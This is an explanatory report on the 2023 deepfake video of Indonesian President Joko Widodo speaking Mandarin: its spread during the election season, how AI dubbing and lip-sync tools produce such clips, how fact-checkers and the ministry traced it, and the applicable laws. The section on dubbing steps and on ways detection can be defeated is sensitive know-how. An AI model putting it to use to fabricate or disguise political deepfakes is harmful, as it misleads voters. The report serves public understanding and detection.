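# The October 2023 deepfake of Indonesian President Joko Widodo speaking Mandarin

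## The video and the election season in which it spread

In late October 2023, a video spread online that appeared to show Indonesia's president, Joko Widodo, whom Indonesians call Jokowi, giving a speech at a podium in fluent Mandarin. The video was a deepfake, meaning a picture, video or recording made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. It combined real footage of a speech Jokowi gave in Washington in 2015 with new Mandarin audio.

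The earliest firm date for the clip is 26 October 2023, when the Ministry of Communication and Information (Kominfo, since 2024 the Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs) listed it in a daily bulletin of false content. Central Java's provincial communications office keeps a copy of the bulletin, *26 Oktober 2023 Isu Hoaks Harian* (Diskominfo Jateng, 2023). Kominfo wrote that the video was circulating on "various digital platforms", without naming any, and that some copies carried the caption "Jokowi speaks Mandarin".

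At the ministry's office the same day, a senior Kominfo official, Semuel Abrijani Pangerapan, called the clip misleading. *Kominfo Ministry Asserts Jokowi's Speech in Chinese Produced by Deepfake* (Lahur, 2023), published in the news magazine Tempo the next morning, reported his remarks and said the clip had gone viral on social media. Somebody must have posted it before the 26th, but neither Kominfo nor Tempo gave the date.

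### The election of February 2024

Indonesians were due to elect a new president on 14 February 2024, just under sixteen weeks after the bulletin. The Conversation's *Deepfakes and disinformation swirl ahead of Indonesian election* (2024) ranks the vote among the largest since AI tools for generating video and audio became widely available. Jokowi was not running because he had been president since October 2014 and the constitution limits presidents to two five-year terms.

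Candidates for president and vice-president had to register in pairs between 19 and 25 October, and Kominfo listed the clip in its bulletin the day after registration closed. Three pairs stood. Anies Baswedan, a former governor of Jakarta, ran with Muhaimin Iskandar, who led the National Awakening Party. Ganjar Pranowo, a former governor of Central Java, ran with Mahfud MD, the coordinating minister for politics, law and security. The defence minister, Prabowo Subianto, chose Gibran Rakabuming Raka, the mayor of Surakarta and Jokowi's eldest son, as his running mate.

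Gibran was 36, and the election law set a minimum age of 40. On 16 October the Constitutional Court partly granted a petition against that rule, allowing younger people who had won elected office, including mayors, to run. The chief justice, Anwar Usman, was Jokowi's brother-in-law. The ruling quickly drew objections. According to a news story that Kominfo linked in Diskominfo Jateng's *02 November 2023 Isu Hoaks Harian* (2023), someone from Surakarta asked the court to limit the exception to governors, which would have excluded mayors. Someone else relabelled the court's building on Google Maps as the "Family Court", and Google removed the label.

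That prank comes just before the Mandarin clip in the 26 October bulletin. The entry after the clip is about a video with a false claim that Megawati Soekarnoputri was furious with Jokowi for meddling in the Indonesian Democratic Party of Struggle (PDI-P). Megawati chaired the party, and Jokowi belonged to it. The party had nominated Ganjar, while Jokowi's son was running with Prabowo.

Jokowi was not on the ballot, but he was still an important figure in the contest, and this led people to make false content about him. One TikTok user presented an old photograph of him making a two-finger sign as support for Prabowo and Gibran. In *Disinformasi foto Jokowi salam dua jari dukung Prabowo-Gibran*, the state news agency ANTARA traced the picture to a walking event in 2014 and quoted a presidential aide who said that Jokowi had no plans yet to campaign. A fake that harmed or flattered the president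 might also have affected support for his son's ticket, but this is an inference from the politics of that month, and nobody has measured such an effect for the Mandarin clip.

Kominfo kept a separate count of false stories about the election, which stood at 98 on the morning of 26 October (Kominfo, *Isu Hoaks Pemilu*, 2023). The communications minister, Budi Arie Setiadi, compared that figure with 10 for the whole of 2022 and said that the rise had steepened from July (ANTARA, 2023).

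Many of the 98 were crude. A typical one was a Facebook video with an alarming title and an old or doctored cover photograph, in which a narrator read out an unrelated news article. People used such videos to claim that the authorities had sealed Ganjar's house in a corruption case and that the court had barred Prabowo for being over 70. The daily bulletin of 26 October has seven entries, including two about forged official letters and one about a claim that sunglasses cause skin cancer. The Mandarin speech is the only entry in which Kominfo suspected AI.

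### Why Mandarin was a loaded choice

The use of Mandarin made the fake speech politically sensitive for Jokowi because calling an Indonesian politician Chinese or communist has long been a way of saying that he is not loyal to the country. In 1965 and 1966, the Indonesian army and its allies killed hundreds of thousands of people whom they accused of communism, and the Indonesian Communist Party (PKI) has been illegal ever since. Under Suharto, who ruled until 1998, officials treated the ethnic Chinese minority as possible sympathisers of communist China and suppressed Chinese-language schools and publishing.

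Opponents used both labels against Jokowi. When he ran for re-election in 2019, online hoaxes accused him of being ethnic Chinese, a communist and anti-Islam, according to The Star's *Jokowi deepfakes*, a Malaysian reprint of a June 2023 Jakarta Post article. Kominfo counted 175 hoaxes in January 2019 and 501 in April, the month of the vote. Jokowi campaigned against hoaxes in general, warning in an October 2018 speech that hoaxes and rumours would degrade Indonesian democracy, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's *Stop Spreading Hoax, President Jokowi Says* (2018). The following March, he told a gathering of Muslim clerics in Central Java that he needed to clear up several allegations against him. The Cabinet Secretariat noted that he had kept silent about them since taking office.

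The rumours continued in 2023. On 18 August, the day after the Independence Day ceremony, a TikTok user posted a television picture of Jokowi and complained that the head of state had worn Chinese clothes to raise the flag. The state news agency, ANTARA, corrected the claim in *Hoaks Jokowi pakai baju China saat upacara HUT RI*. In November, three weeks after the Mandarin clip, Tempo checked a false story that "children of the PKI" (the Indonesian Communist Party) had met Jokowi to discuss how to oppose people who rejected the party. Kominfo linked to Tempo's check in Diskominfo Jateng's *17 November 2023 Isu Hoaks Harian* (2023).

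China was also in the news because Jokowi had met President Xi Jinping in Beijing on 17 October, nine days before the bulletin (Cabinet Secretariat, *Remarks by President Joko Widodo at the Bilateral Meeting with President Xi*, 2023).

No one has shown that the clip's maker meant to exploit the rumours or had the Beijing visit in mind. The history makes a hostile motive plausible, and some viewers probably took the speech as confirmation of what they already suspected. Other facts make malice less likely. The one caption on record makes no accusation and mentions neither Chinese ancestry nor communism. A viewer could as easily read it as praise for a president with a gift for languages. Kominfo did not connect the clip to the older rumours in its bulletin or in the remarks that Tempo printed. By October 2023, Indonesians had also been making AI clips of Jokowi for months, mostly for fun.

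### Earlier AI clips of the president

The best documented of these is a recording that a Twitter user posted on 28 April 2023, in which Jokowi seemed to sing "Asmalibrasi", a hit by the Semarang band Soegi Bornean. In *Jokowi deepfakes*, the Jakarta Post article that The Star reprinted, Harish (2023) reported that the recording had more than 5 million views on Twitter, with over 10,000 retweets and 37,000 likes. On TikTok, which Harish described as popular with first-time voters, it drew more than 188,000 likes and 5,000 comments.

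By June 2023 people had uploaded dozens of such covers to YouTube, including Jokowi's versions of "Cupid", by the South Korean group Fifty Fifty, and "Seventeen", by the Jakarta pop group JKT48. One Twitter user put Jokowi's face on Alex Turner, the singer of the British rock band Arctic Monkeys, and changed Turner's voice to match. The Mandarin clip from October instead shows Jokowi himself at a real event, with different speech.

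The love song covers were unlikely to change anyone's vote, but they show that ordinary people could make deepfakes before the October clip appeared. Wisnu Jatmiko, a professor of AI and robotics at the University of Indonesia, told The Jakarta Post that tools of a kind once limited to big-budget films had become easy to use, and that one face-swapping program, DeepFaceLab, was free to download. The covers also show that a joke can deceive people unintentionally. Soegi Bornean's own guitarist, Aditya Ilyas Saputra, said he at first thought the president was really singing.

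Some early fakes were less benign. In July 2022, according to The Star, a deepfake appeared in which Anies seemed to support a charity worker accused of embezzlement, apparently to discredit Anies. OECD's *Uploader Arrested for AI-Generated Deepfake Video of President Jokowi as Egyptian Queen* (2023), an entry in the organisation's database of AI incidents, describes the arrest of a Twitter user who had put Jokowi's face on Queen Nefertiti. The entry's summary is AI-generated, so it is weak evidence that the arrest happened.

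### How far the clip travelled

The public record includes an upload date, an account name and audience figures for the "Asmalibrasi" cover, but not for the Mandarin clip. Reporters and officials called the clip "viral", but neither Kominfo nor Tempo's news report identified a first post or gave a view count, and nobody has publicly named its maker.

There are indirect signs that the clip reached many people. Tempo's fact-checking desk examined it separately from the news report, and CIMPLE Explorer, an index of fact checks developed at the French research school EURECOM, lists the claim that Jokowi gave a podium speech in Mandarin as "not credible". The news agency AFP also debunked social media posts that shared the clip. Kominfo's denial ranked first in the *Top 3 News of the Week* in Tempo's English edition. That ranking reflects the prominence of the correction, whose audience may differ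 considerably from that of the fake.

The video's potential audience on social media was about half of Indonesia's population. Around 67 percent of Indonesians had internet access in 2022, and 74 percent of those used it for social media, according to ISEAS, a research institute in Singapore. The number of people who saw the video is unknown.

The most direct statement that people believed the video comes from Gede Arga Adrian's *What is Deepfake* (2023), published on Universitas Muhammadiyah Surakarta's website. Adrian reported that the video had caused a commotion online and fooled many people, though many others called it a hoax. He gave no figures and quoted no one who had believed it. Endang Wahyu Pamungkas, the informatics lecturer he interviewed on 2 November, thought the approaching election had "added fuel to the fire".

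On the day of that interview, Budi Arie, the communications minister, cited the clip to journalists as a sign of an "extraordinary sophistication of hoaxes" and asked the media to help counter such material, according to VOI's *Invite Media To Participate In Fighting, Minister Of Communication And Information Budi*. VOI also reported that his deputy, Nezar Patria, used the clip as an example of the threat from deepfakes. Neither man offered evidence of how many people it had misled.

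The origin of a similar fake from the following month is better documented. In November 2023 social media users shared a clip in which Xi Jinping seemed to address a dinner in San Francisco in English. AFP found a longer version on a YouTube account devoted to mocking Xi, posted on 18 November with "[AI]" in the title. Two days later a Facebook user shared the clip with a caption that gave no hint that it was fake. AFP also found comments from people who took it for real, including one who marvelled at Xi's "very British accent". The Jokowi clip may also have begun as labelled satire, but it could just as well have been a deliberate smear or somebody trying out new software. Without the first post, there is no way to tell.

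*Indonesian government encourages ethical AI to tackle deepfakes*, which Yuniar wrote for the public-sector news site GovInsider after the election, describes a single October video of Jokowi speaking "in Mandarin and Arabic". Descriptions from the time, by Kominfo, Tempo and the university in Surakarta, mention only Mandarin. Tempo did check a clip in both languages, but the speaker was Prabowo, as shown by the title of the CIMPLE Explorer index entry, *Keliru, Video dengan Klaim Prabowo Berpidato Menggunakan Bahasa Arab dan Mandarin*. Yuniar probably confused the two clips. A separate clip of Jokowi in Arabic could exist, but the October 2023 evidence supports only a speech in Mandarin.

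## How a recorded speech is made to play in another language

### The dinner speech of 2015

The pictures in the Mandarin clip come from a dinner in Jokowi's honour in Washington on 26 October 2015, eight years to the day before Kominfo listed the clip. According to *Dinner in Honor of President Joko Widodo* (2015), by the United States-Indonesia Society (USINDO), USINDO hosted the dinner with the US Chamber of Commerce and the US-ASEAN Business Council. USINDO is a non-governmental organisation that promotes ties between the two countries. The audience was 250 business people and policymakers, according to *This is Indonesia-US US$ 20 Billion Business Agreement* (2015), by Indonesia's Cabinet Secretariat.

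The recording was publicly available. USINDO uploaded it to YouTube on 13 November 2015, according to Lahur. USINDO also linked to a video of the speech in its *President's Report on Programs and Activities* (2015), dated 14 November. Kominfo later matched the clip to the YouTube upload.

Accounts differ on which language Jokowi spoke at the dinner. Lahur wrote that it was Indonesian, but Universitas Muhammadiyah Surakarta called it an English speech. *Dampak Penyalahgunaan Deepfake dalam Memanipulasi Visual* (Zahro, Fadhilah and colleagues, 2024), a study from the State University of Malang, also called it English. The Malang team traced the original video to compare it with the clip, so their description deserves some weight, although they could have repeated earlier coverage.

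Jokowi had spoken Indonesian through an interpreter at the White House that afternoon, according to an editors' note to Obama's *Remarks Following a Meeting With President Joko "Jokowi" Widodo of Indonesia*. This fits Lahur's version. But a president may well speak his own language in a diplomatic meeting and then read a speech in English to business people a few hours later. English seems somewhat more likely, but the question is still open.

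It is also unclear whether the Mandarin words translate what Jokowi said, because neither the university in Surakarta nor the Malang team quoted them. Zahro and colleagues wrote that the clip contained provocative language and a "SARA" issue, an Indonesian abbreviation for sensitive matters of ethnicity, religion, race and relations between social groups. A faithful translation of a speech to business guests would hardly be provocative, so either the maker wrote new words or the researchers counted the use of Mandarin itself as an ethnic provocation. The exact words probably mattered little to most viewers, since the team noticed that commenters tended not to understand them.

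### The steps of AI dubbing

AI dubbing software translates recorded speech, speaks the translation in a copy of the speaker's voice and redraws the mouth to match. The table uses a sentence from the dinner as an example. Sudirman Said (2015), then Indonesia's energy minister, described the speech in *Catatan Ringan Menyertai Kunjungan Presiden Jokowi ke Amerika*, a note that a blog reposted. He recalled that Jokowi praised the products of Apple co-founder Steve Jobs and ended with a remark that Said gave in Indonesian as "Kesederhanaan adalah refleksi dari kecerdasan", or "Simplicity is a reflection of intelligence." Said may have been translating from English, and nobody has shown that the clip includes this passage. The table assumes that Jokowi said it in Indonesian and uses one possible Mandarin translation.

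| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription | Jokowi's recorded voice | The Indonesian sentence as text |
| Translation | The Indonesian text | 简单是智慧的体现 (*jiǎndān shì zhìhuì de tǐxiàn*) |
| Voice cloning | The Chinese text and a sample of Jokowi's voice | A recording of the Mandarin sentence in a voice like his |
| Fitting the timing | The Mandarin recording and the length of the original sentence | Mandarin speech that fills the same stretch of video |
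| Redrawing the mouth | The fitted recording and the original pictures | Pictures in which his lips move with the Mandarin |

The most common mistake in transcription is to confuse words that sound alike. If the software transcribed *kecerdasan* (intelligence) as *kekerasan* (violence), Jokowi would tell his hosts that simplicity is a reflection of violence. A similar error occurred in the November 2023 clip of Xi Jinping speaking English. AFP found that the fake Xi promised that China "does not read books from the United States", while in the official transcript he promises that China never bets against the United States. In Chinese, *dǔ shū* (losing a bet) and *dú shū* (reading books) differ only in the tone of the first syllable. The software probably mistranscribed the phrase and then correctly translated the wrong words.

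Translation software has to choose between meanings, often with little context. *Kesederhanaan* can mean simplicity of design or a modest way of life, so a program that translated the sentence without the lines about Jobs could make Jokowi appear to praise thrift. The wording may also become cruder, as in the Xi clip, where "misguided actions" in the official English translation became "wrong actions".

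Voice cloning uses a sample of a person's voice to generate new speech that sounds like them. The model has already learned from many other speakers how written words sound, and it takes the pitch and character of the voice from the sample, so it needs no recording of Jokowi speaking Mandarin. The result may have a foreign accent or flat intonation, and in Mandarin a wrong tone can turn one word into another.

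The software then has to fit the new speech into the original video. The example has 18 syllables in Indonesian but only 8 in Mandarin. The software can slow the speech down, add pauses or change the speed of the video. If it does this badly, the speaker drawls, or his gestures fall on the wrong words.

In the last step, a lip-sync model redraws the mouth in each video frame to fit the new soundtrack. In the Indonesian sentence, Jokowi's upper teeth would touch his lower lip for the "f" in *refleksi*. The Mandarin version has no "f", but the speaker rounds his lips for *huì*. If the video kept the original mouth movements, an attentive viewer could notice that they did not match the sound.

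Prajwal and colleagues published Wav2Lip, an early and influential lip-sync model, in 2020. It takes a picture of a face with the lower half hidden, another picture of the same person and a short clip of the new audio, and it fills in the hidden half. During training, a second network checked whether the lips matched the sound, and the model learned from its errors. Wav2Lip worked on people who were not in its training data, so users did not have to train it on hours of footage of one politician. However, it drew faces at low resolution, which often left the mouth and teeth blurred. The software may also paint over a hand or microphone in front of the mouth.

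Someone who wants to make a politician appear to say something new can skip the first two steps and type a script in Mandarin. The remaining steps are the same, so viewers cannot tell from a convincing mouth and voice whether the words are a translation.

### Dubbing tools in October 2023

By the time the Jokowi clip spread, one website could do all five steps. On 3 August 2023, Joshua Xu, a founder of the video company HeyGen, announced a feature that would translate videos within minutes. Users would upload a video, choose a language and press a button. EDMO BELUX (2023), the Belgian and Luxembourg branch of a European network that studies disinformation, fact-checked an early example. In September, a Nigerian content creator shared a clip of the Argentine footballer Lionel Messi speaking excellent English and told viewers to check that his lips matched the words. They did, but HeyGen's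 logo was in the corner. Messi had said the same things in Spanish at a press conference on 17 August. The fact-checkers also found the clip on the account of an AI enthusiast, whose caption said that AI could make anyone speak English.

Mandarin clips of the American singer Taylor Swift became popular in October. The China Project's *Deepfake Mandarin-speaking Taylor Swift goes viral in China, prompting mixed reactions* reported that one clip, posted on the Chinese platform Weibo on 21 October, had more than 6 million views. In it, Swift appears to describe her travels in Italy, France and Japan on a talk show. Citing Chinese media, the outlet identified the tool as HeyGen's Video Translate, which could translate footage into 14 languages, including Mandarin and Arabic, while copying the speaker's voice and adjusting the lips. Chan (2023), in *Deepfake video of Taylor Swift speaking Mandarin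 sparks discussion over AI*, which The Jakarta Post carried on 30 October, noted that Swift's Mandarin had a slight American accent. One Weibo user worried that people would easily believe fake news made this way.

Since January 2023, China had required deepfakes to carry labels and to have the consent of the people they depict. But HeyGen had moved from Shenzhen to Los Angeles, and The China Project noted that the Chinese rules no longer applied to it.

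Kominfo listed the Jokowi clip five days after that Swift video appeared. The timing makes it plausible that the maker used HeyGen or followed the trend, and HeyGen supported Mandarin. But this evidence is circumstantial. Nobody has publicly tied the Jokowi clip to HeyGen, and the descriptions from Surakarta and Malang do not mention a watermark like the one on the Messi clip. The maker could also have combined a separate voice-cloning program with a lip-sync model. The date of the first post is unknown, so the Jokowi clip may even be older than the Swift videos.

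Fact-checkers did identify the tool used for a November 2023 clip of the American president, Joe Biden, speaking Chinese. A check by Hong Kong Baptist University attributed the soundtrack to HeyGen's voice cloning, and a user called murmur quoted it on Cofacts, a Taiwanese site where volunteers answer questions about rumours. The footage showed Biden at a summit on 15 November, with a caption joking that it was now his turn to speak Chinese.

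The joke probably referred to the English-speaking Xi, whose dinner speech was on the same day as Biden's. Taiwan FactCheck Center's *【易生誤解】網傳影片「習近平赴美舊金山全程英文演講」?* (2023) explains that the Xi clip mocked his poor English, but lost its AI label and satirical context when people shared it elsewhere. Most of the comments the centre looked at praised his fluency. Some complained that he kept looking down at his script, as the real Xi had done in the original footage.

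The maker had put the label only in the video's title and description, which are not copied when somebody downloads the video and uploads it again. A mark in the picture, like HeyGen's logo on the Messi clip, remains unless somebody crops or covers it.

### Signs of editing in the picture

Endang Wahyu Pamungkas, the informatics lecturer in Surakarta, gave an early explanation of how the Jokowi clip was made. He told Universitas Muhammadiyah Surakarta that the AI had gathered data from people speaking Mandarin and adjusted it to the president's facial expressions. He said deepfakes are generally made with generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images or sound and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones.

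This explanation is a reasonable introduction for the public, but Endang did not describe examining the file. Developers normally collect speech from many people when they train a model, long before a user uploads a video of the president. In dubbing, the software mainly changes the mouth to match the new speech, rather than the other way round. Some lip-sync models, including Wav2Lip, do use adversarial training, but nobody has established which model the clip's maker used.

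Between April and August 2024, the Malang team of Zahro and colleagues compared the picture in three suspected deepfakes, using a checklist adapted from one by Matt Groh and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Its eight items are changes to the face; skin texture compared with the hair; eyebrows and shadows around the eyes; glare; facial hair; moles and other marks; blinking; and lip movements. For each item, the researchers marked whether they saw signs of a deepfake.

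| Clip | Score | Some of the signs |
|---|---|---|
| Jokowi speaking Mandarin | 70% | Different moles, an uneven right eyelid, forehead wrinkles, a different ear colour, teeth extending over the lower lip |
| Prabowo speaking Arabic | 50% | Smoother skin, darker moles, unnatural lip movements |
| Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, calling for surrender to Russia | 75% | A more oval face, very smooth skin, eyebrows that hardly move, unnatural lip movements |

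The 70% score for the Jokowi video cannot be reproduced from the checklist. The list has eight yes-or-no items, each worth 12.5 percentage points, so five signs make 62.5% and six make 75%. The other two clips' scores, 50% and 75%, match four and six signs. The researchers may have given partial marks or counted signs that are not on the list, such as the colour of the ear, but they did not explain their calculation. Even a correct score would be only the share of items ticked, not the probability that the video is fake.

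The study also lacks a control, because the researchers found the original videos but did not report scores for them. An untouched video might also show smooth skin or faint moles, especially after several rounds of compression on social media. Without a score for the real 2015 speech, it is hard to tell whether 70% is high.

Several of the signs are in Jokowi's eyelid, forehead and ears, which a lip-sync model does not need to change. Those differences could come from compression, or from a program that altered the whole face. The teeth are more relevant because they are in the area that a lip-sync model redraws. In AP's *Video of Biden singing ‘Baby Shark’ is a deepfake*, Groh recommended looking at that area and pointed to the cheeks and lips, which looked less smooth than the rest of the video.

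The clearest physical evidence in the Malang study is in the Prabowo clip, where part of one of his fingers vanishes under the new mouth. A real camera could not produce this, but it is the kind of error a program makes when it redraws a mouth without accounting for a hand in front of it. The clip still received the lowest score of the three because the checklist has no item for missing fingers, even though one specific error can be much better evidence than a long list of vague ones.

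Zahro and colleagues also interviewed social media users, including school pupils, university students and workers, about how they reacted to deepfakes. People who knew little about the technology tended to believe what they saw. Those who knew more were usually harder to fool, but some still believed a clip when its subject concerned them personally. The team gave no proportions, and the interviews took place in one city months after the election, so they suggest why someone might have believed the Mandarin speech but not how many people did.

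### Checking newer clips against the original

Fact-checkers still rely heavily on finding the original footage. In March 2025, social media users shared a video of the Philippine vice-president, Sara Duterte, discussing her father's arrest in fluent Mandarin. AFP's *Clip of Sara Duterte speaking up on father's arrest in fluent Mandarin* traced the footage to a press briefing in The Hague, where she spoke no Mandarin. Because Duterte had spoken some Mandarin in earlier recordings, though not nearly as well, checking only whether she knew the language would have been less conclusive than comparing the video with the briefing.

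A video from March 2026 seemed to show India's army chief, Upendra Dwivedi, saying in an interview that India was watching Iran closely and that Israel was a close ally. Factcheck Lab (2026), a Hong Kong fact-checking group, found the original interview and matched 57 seconds of it to the altered version, apart from two brief shots of the interviewer. In the original, Dwivedi was talking about an Indian military operation against Pakistan, and his mouth movements were different. AFP had separately run the audio through a cloned-voice detector, which gave a 99% chance that AI had generated it.

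That last test can help show whether the Mandarin voice is a clone of Jokowi's or a recording of a human impersonator, which the Malang checklist cannot do because all eight of its items concern the face. A detector's score would not settle the question alone, because detectors also make mistakes. But the original speech is available, and comparing the video with it gives much firmer evidence of editing than facial details such as ear colour.

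## How the communications ministry identified the video, and what the law allowed

### Matching the clip to its source

Kominfo identified the clip by finding its source footage. In its bulletin of 26 October, archived by Diskominfo Jateng, the ministry wrote that the images were identical to those in USINDO's 2015 YouTube upload, and that Jokowi had not used Mandarin in that speech. It linked to the upload and to USINDO's page about the dinner so readers could compare the two videos. Semuel Pangerapan, the ministry's director general of informatics applications, gave reporters the same explanation that day.

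This works well on a dubbed video because a lip-sync model leaves the speaker's clothes, his gestures, the room behind him and the camera cuts unchanged. A broadcaster may innocently lay an interpreter's voice over a speech, but that does not alter the speaker's lips. USINDO's recording had been public for eight years, so it was also easy to tell which version came first. The finding holds whether Jokowi spoke Indonesian or English that evening.

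The comparison cannot show how someone edited the video, and Kominfo did not describe any audio analysis. Usman Kansong, another director general at the ministry, later told Yuniar that there was no specific technology for identifying deepfakes. Detection programs do exist, but Endang, the lecturer in Surakarta, warned that people can edit a video to evade them. He advised the public to search for similar content online, which is roughly what the ministry did.

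The method depends on finding the original video, so it would fail if the maker had used a private recording or if the only public copy had disappeared. A video generated entirely from a written description has no original, and a fake phone call has no pictures to match. Cropping or mirroring the footage can defeat an automatic image search, although a person who already suspects which speech was used can still compare the two videos by eye. A failed search also proves very little, since a genuine recording of a new event has no earlier version either.

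Kominfo was more careful than much of the coverage. It stated as fact that the video was a misleading edit, but wrote only that the editor was "suspected" (*diduga*) of using deepfake technology. Semuel made the same distinction, saying that the edit "allegedly" used AI. Lahur quoted him accurately, but the article's headline described the speech as "produced by deepfake", and its opening paragraph reported that the ministry had confirmed this. A week later, Budi Arie, the communications minister, dropped the qualification, telling journalists that the people spreading such hoaxes "use deepfakes".

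Kominfo labelled the clip *disinformasi*, while Lahur called it "a hoax or disinformation". Three of the seven entries that day, the two forged letters and the claim about sunglasses, are labelled *hoaks*. The other four, all labelled *disinformasi*, concern politicians or the Constitutional Court. Kominfo did not define either word in the bulletin. Researchers often reserve "disinformation" for falsehoods that people spread deliberately to mislead. The only reason Kominfo gave for the label was that Jokowi had not spoken Mandarin, which establishes that the video was false but not what its maker intended.

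### Statements, but no recorded arrest

At a press conference on election hoaxes the day after the bulletin, Budi Arie said the ministry had asked Meta, the owner of Facebook, to remove 454 pieces of content, according to Gutzy Asia's *Indonesia's Ministry of Communication and Information alerts public of surge* (2023). Semuel urged people to rely on mainstream media and said it was important to suppress hoaxes that closely resembled authentic material. Gutzy Asia mentioned the Mandarin clip and said the ministry had taken steps to label and take down disinformation in general, but did not report a request to remove this video.

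Budi Arie discussed the clip again on 2 November, warning that such material could create "bad perceptions" among the public if it wasn't handled properly, VOI reported. His deputy, Nezar Patria, cited it on 5 December as an example of what he called "information disorder". According to VOI, Nezar said the president could speak Mandarin very smoothly and then "the next day" appear in Arabic. He may have been describing a real second clip or a hypothetical one, and VOI's English text is a machine translation. His remark could explain why GovInsider later mentioned Arabic.

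Nezar also announced a circular on AI ethics, which Budi Arie issued later that month to public and private organisations that develop or use AI. According to Yuniar, its main points are that AI should support human activity, that it should respect privacy and personal data, and that governments, technology providers and users should all watch for misuse. The ministry "encourages" organisations to follow the circular, but it is guidance, so the anonymous maker of a deepfake would face no penalty for ignoring it.

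There is no public record of a police inquiry, an arrest or a removal order over the Mandarin clip, though Kominfo may have asked platforms to take down copies without announcing it. OECD's *Deepfake AI Video of President Jokowi Causes Public Misinformation in Indonesia*, an entry in the organisation's incident database, classes the clip as a hazard, meaning it could plausibly lead to harm, because no concrete harm had been reported. The OECD lists the Nefertiti video as an incident, citing the reported arrest and accusations of defamation. Both entries are AI-written and contain too little detail to explain why one uploader might have attracted police attention and the other did not.

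### The ministry's removal system

Since 2018, Kominfo has used an AI-based crawler called AIS to search the internet for pornography, hate speech, threats and fake news. Usman told Yuniar that the crawler could sort up to millions of links. Staff also act on reports from the public. The ministry then orders the company hosting the material to remove it within 48 hours, and works with the cybercrime directorate of the national police. Nobody has reported whether the crawler, a member of the public or an official first found the Mandarin speech.

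By Kominfo's count, 3,235 election hoaxes had circulated on social media and search engines since 17 July 2023, and platforms had taken down 1,971 of them, or 61 percent. The October count was only 98 false stories. The months in between explain some of the difference, but the requests to Meta in October already covered more pieces of content than that. This suggests that the ministry counted each story once and its copies separately, and the larger figure appears to be a count of copies.

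The total does not show how many items were deepfakes, how quickly they came down, or why 1,264 stayed up. Platforms may have refused some requests and still been considering others. Fast removal matters most when a video is already going viral, because people can download it and repost it before a two-day deadline runs out.

The government's power to issue these orders comes from the Electronic Information and Transactions Law (ITE Law), Indonesia's main statute on online content. Jokowi signed its second amendment on 2 January 2024, six weeks before the election. Article 40, as amended by the Republic of Indonesia's *Undang-Undang Republik Indonesia Nomor 1 Tahun 2024* (2024), or Law 1/2024, lets the government cut off access to unlawful content or order a platform to do so. That covers blocking, closing accounts and deleting posts. A new Article 40A lets the government order platforms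 to change their systems or take other steps. The government can warn, fine, suspend or block platforms that disobey.

Article 40 lets officials block content without a court's approval, but only if the content breaks the law. Whether Kominfo could properly order the removal of the Mandarin speech therefore depends partly on whether the speech was illegal.

### Whether the clip broke the law

Indonesia had no rules specific to deepfakes when the clip spread, so a prosecutor would have needed a more general offence. Universitas Muhammadiyah Surakarta cited Article 28(1) of the ITE Law, which covers false information that causes losses to consumers in electronic transactions and carries a maximum of six years in prison and a fine of one billion rupiah. The article would fit a deepfake advertisement that tricks people into sending money, but nobody was selling anything in the Mandarin speech.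 The 2024 amendment made it clearer that the article did not fit the video, because it required the loss to be "material".

The table compares the clip with the main offences that applied at the time or came later.

| Offence | What a prosecutor has to show | Difficulty with this clip |
|---|---|---|
| ITE Law, Article 28(1) | Consumers lost money in an electronic transaction | There was no transaction |
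| ITE Law, Article 28(2) | The message stirred up hatred over ethnicity, religion or a similar trait | Nobody has published the Mandarin words |
| ITE Law, Article 35 | Somebody altered a recording so that people would take it for authentic | The maker and the purpose are unknown |
| Law 1/1946, Articles 14 and 15 | The accused spread false or unreliable news of a kind likely to cause public uproar | The only reported commotion was online |
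| ITE Law, Article 27A (from January 2024) | The accused attacked a person's honour with a public accusation, and the victim complained | The known caption accuses Jokowi of nothing |
| ITE Law, Article 28(3) (from January 2024) | The accused knowingly spread false news that caused physical unrest | Nobody reported any unrest |

Article 35 is probably the closest fit, because it covers manipulation itself and does not require a riot or a financial loss. It carries up to 12 years in prison, but it applies only if the person intended the material to be taken as authentic. Someone who posted the video as labelled satire, as the maker of the English-speaking Xi Jinping clip did, could argue that he had no such intent. That would be harder to argue for someone who removed the label and reposted the video.

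Article 28(2) might have applied if the new speech was as provocative as Zahro and colleagues in Malang reported, but fluent Mandarin alone would hardly count as incitement.

The two newer ITE offences could not ordinarily apply to an upload from October 2023, though they could apply to somebody who shared the clip again after the amendment took effect. Article 28(3) would still have been a poor fit, because the law's official explanation defines "unrest" as a disturbance of public order in physical space, not digital space. The online commotion that the university in Surakarta described would therefore not have counted.

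A defamation case under Article 27A would have required a complaint from Jokowi himself. Yuniar wrote more broadly that hoaxes are complaint offences, meaning the police cannot act unless somebody reports a crime or a loss. This is true of defamation, but Law 1/2024 does not require a complaint for false news that causes unrest.

### False-news offences in court

Two of the offences in the table came from a 1946 law. Their word for public uproar, *keonaran*, was vague, and *Redefinisi Himpunan "Keonaran" di Ruang Siber*, a legal analysis of the later reforms, says it served for decades as an instrument of social control. The Constitutional Court annulled both provisions after the clip appeared. Paramudhita (2026), in *Implications of Constitutional Court Decision number 78/PUU-XXI/2023 on Hoax Law Enforcement*, examines how that ruling relates to the false-news offence in Indonesia's new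 Criminal Code.

In a later ruling (115/PUU-XXII/2024), the court kept Article 28(3) of the ITE Law but held that "unrest" must mean unrest in physical space, which turned a line in the official explanation into a binding limit. VOI's *Momentum Memberedel Pasal Karet* reported that ICJR, an Indonesian criminal justice reform group, wanted lawmakers to go further and drop the false-news articles from the new code as well.

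The new code took effect in January 2026 and replaced Article 28(3). Its false-news offences are in Articles 263 and 264, which parliament adjusted in Law 1/2026. Four law students challenged them. According to the Constitutional Court's *Importance of Public-Interest Parameters in Setting Limits on Free Expression* (2026), they considered terms such as "uncertain", "exaggerated" and "incomplete" news too vague for a criminal law. They pointed out that students often work with figures that an official body later updates, so a police officer could treat an honest use of the older figure as incomplete news.

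Rudianto Lallo, who spoke for parliament in April 2026, answered that lawmakers had already narrowed the offence by making public unrest a condition for punishment and deleting a paragraph that covered people who merely should have suspected that a story was false and might cause unrest. CRPG's *Constitutional Review of the Criminal Penalty Adjustment Law* (2026) reports that the court rejected the students' petition on 12 August 2026, on the ground that drafting criminal offences is the legislature's job. CRPG's summary is AI-generated, so the outcome needs checking against the ruling.

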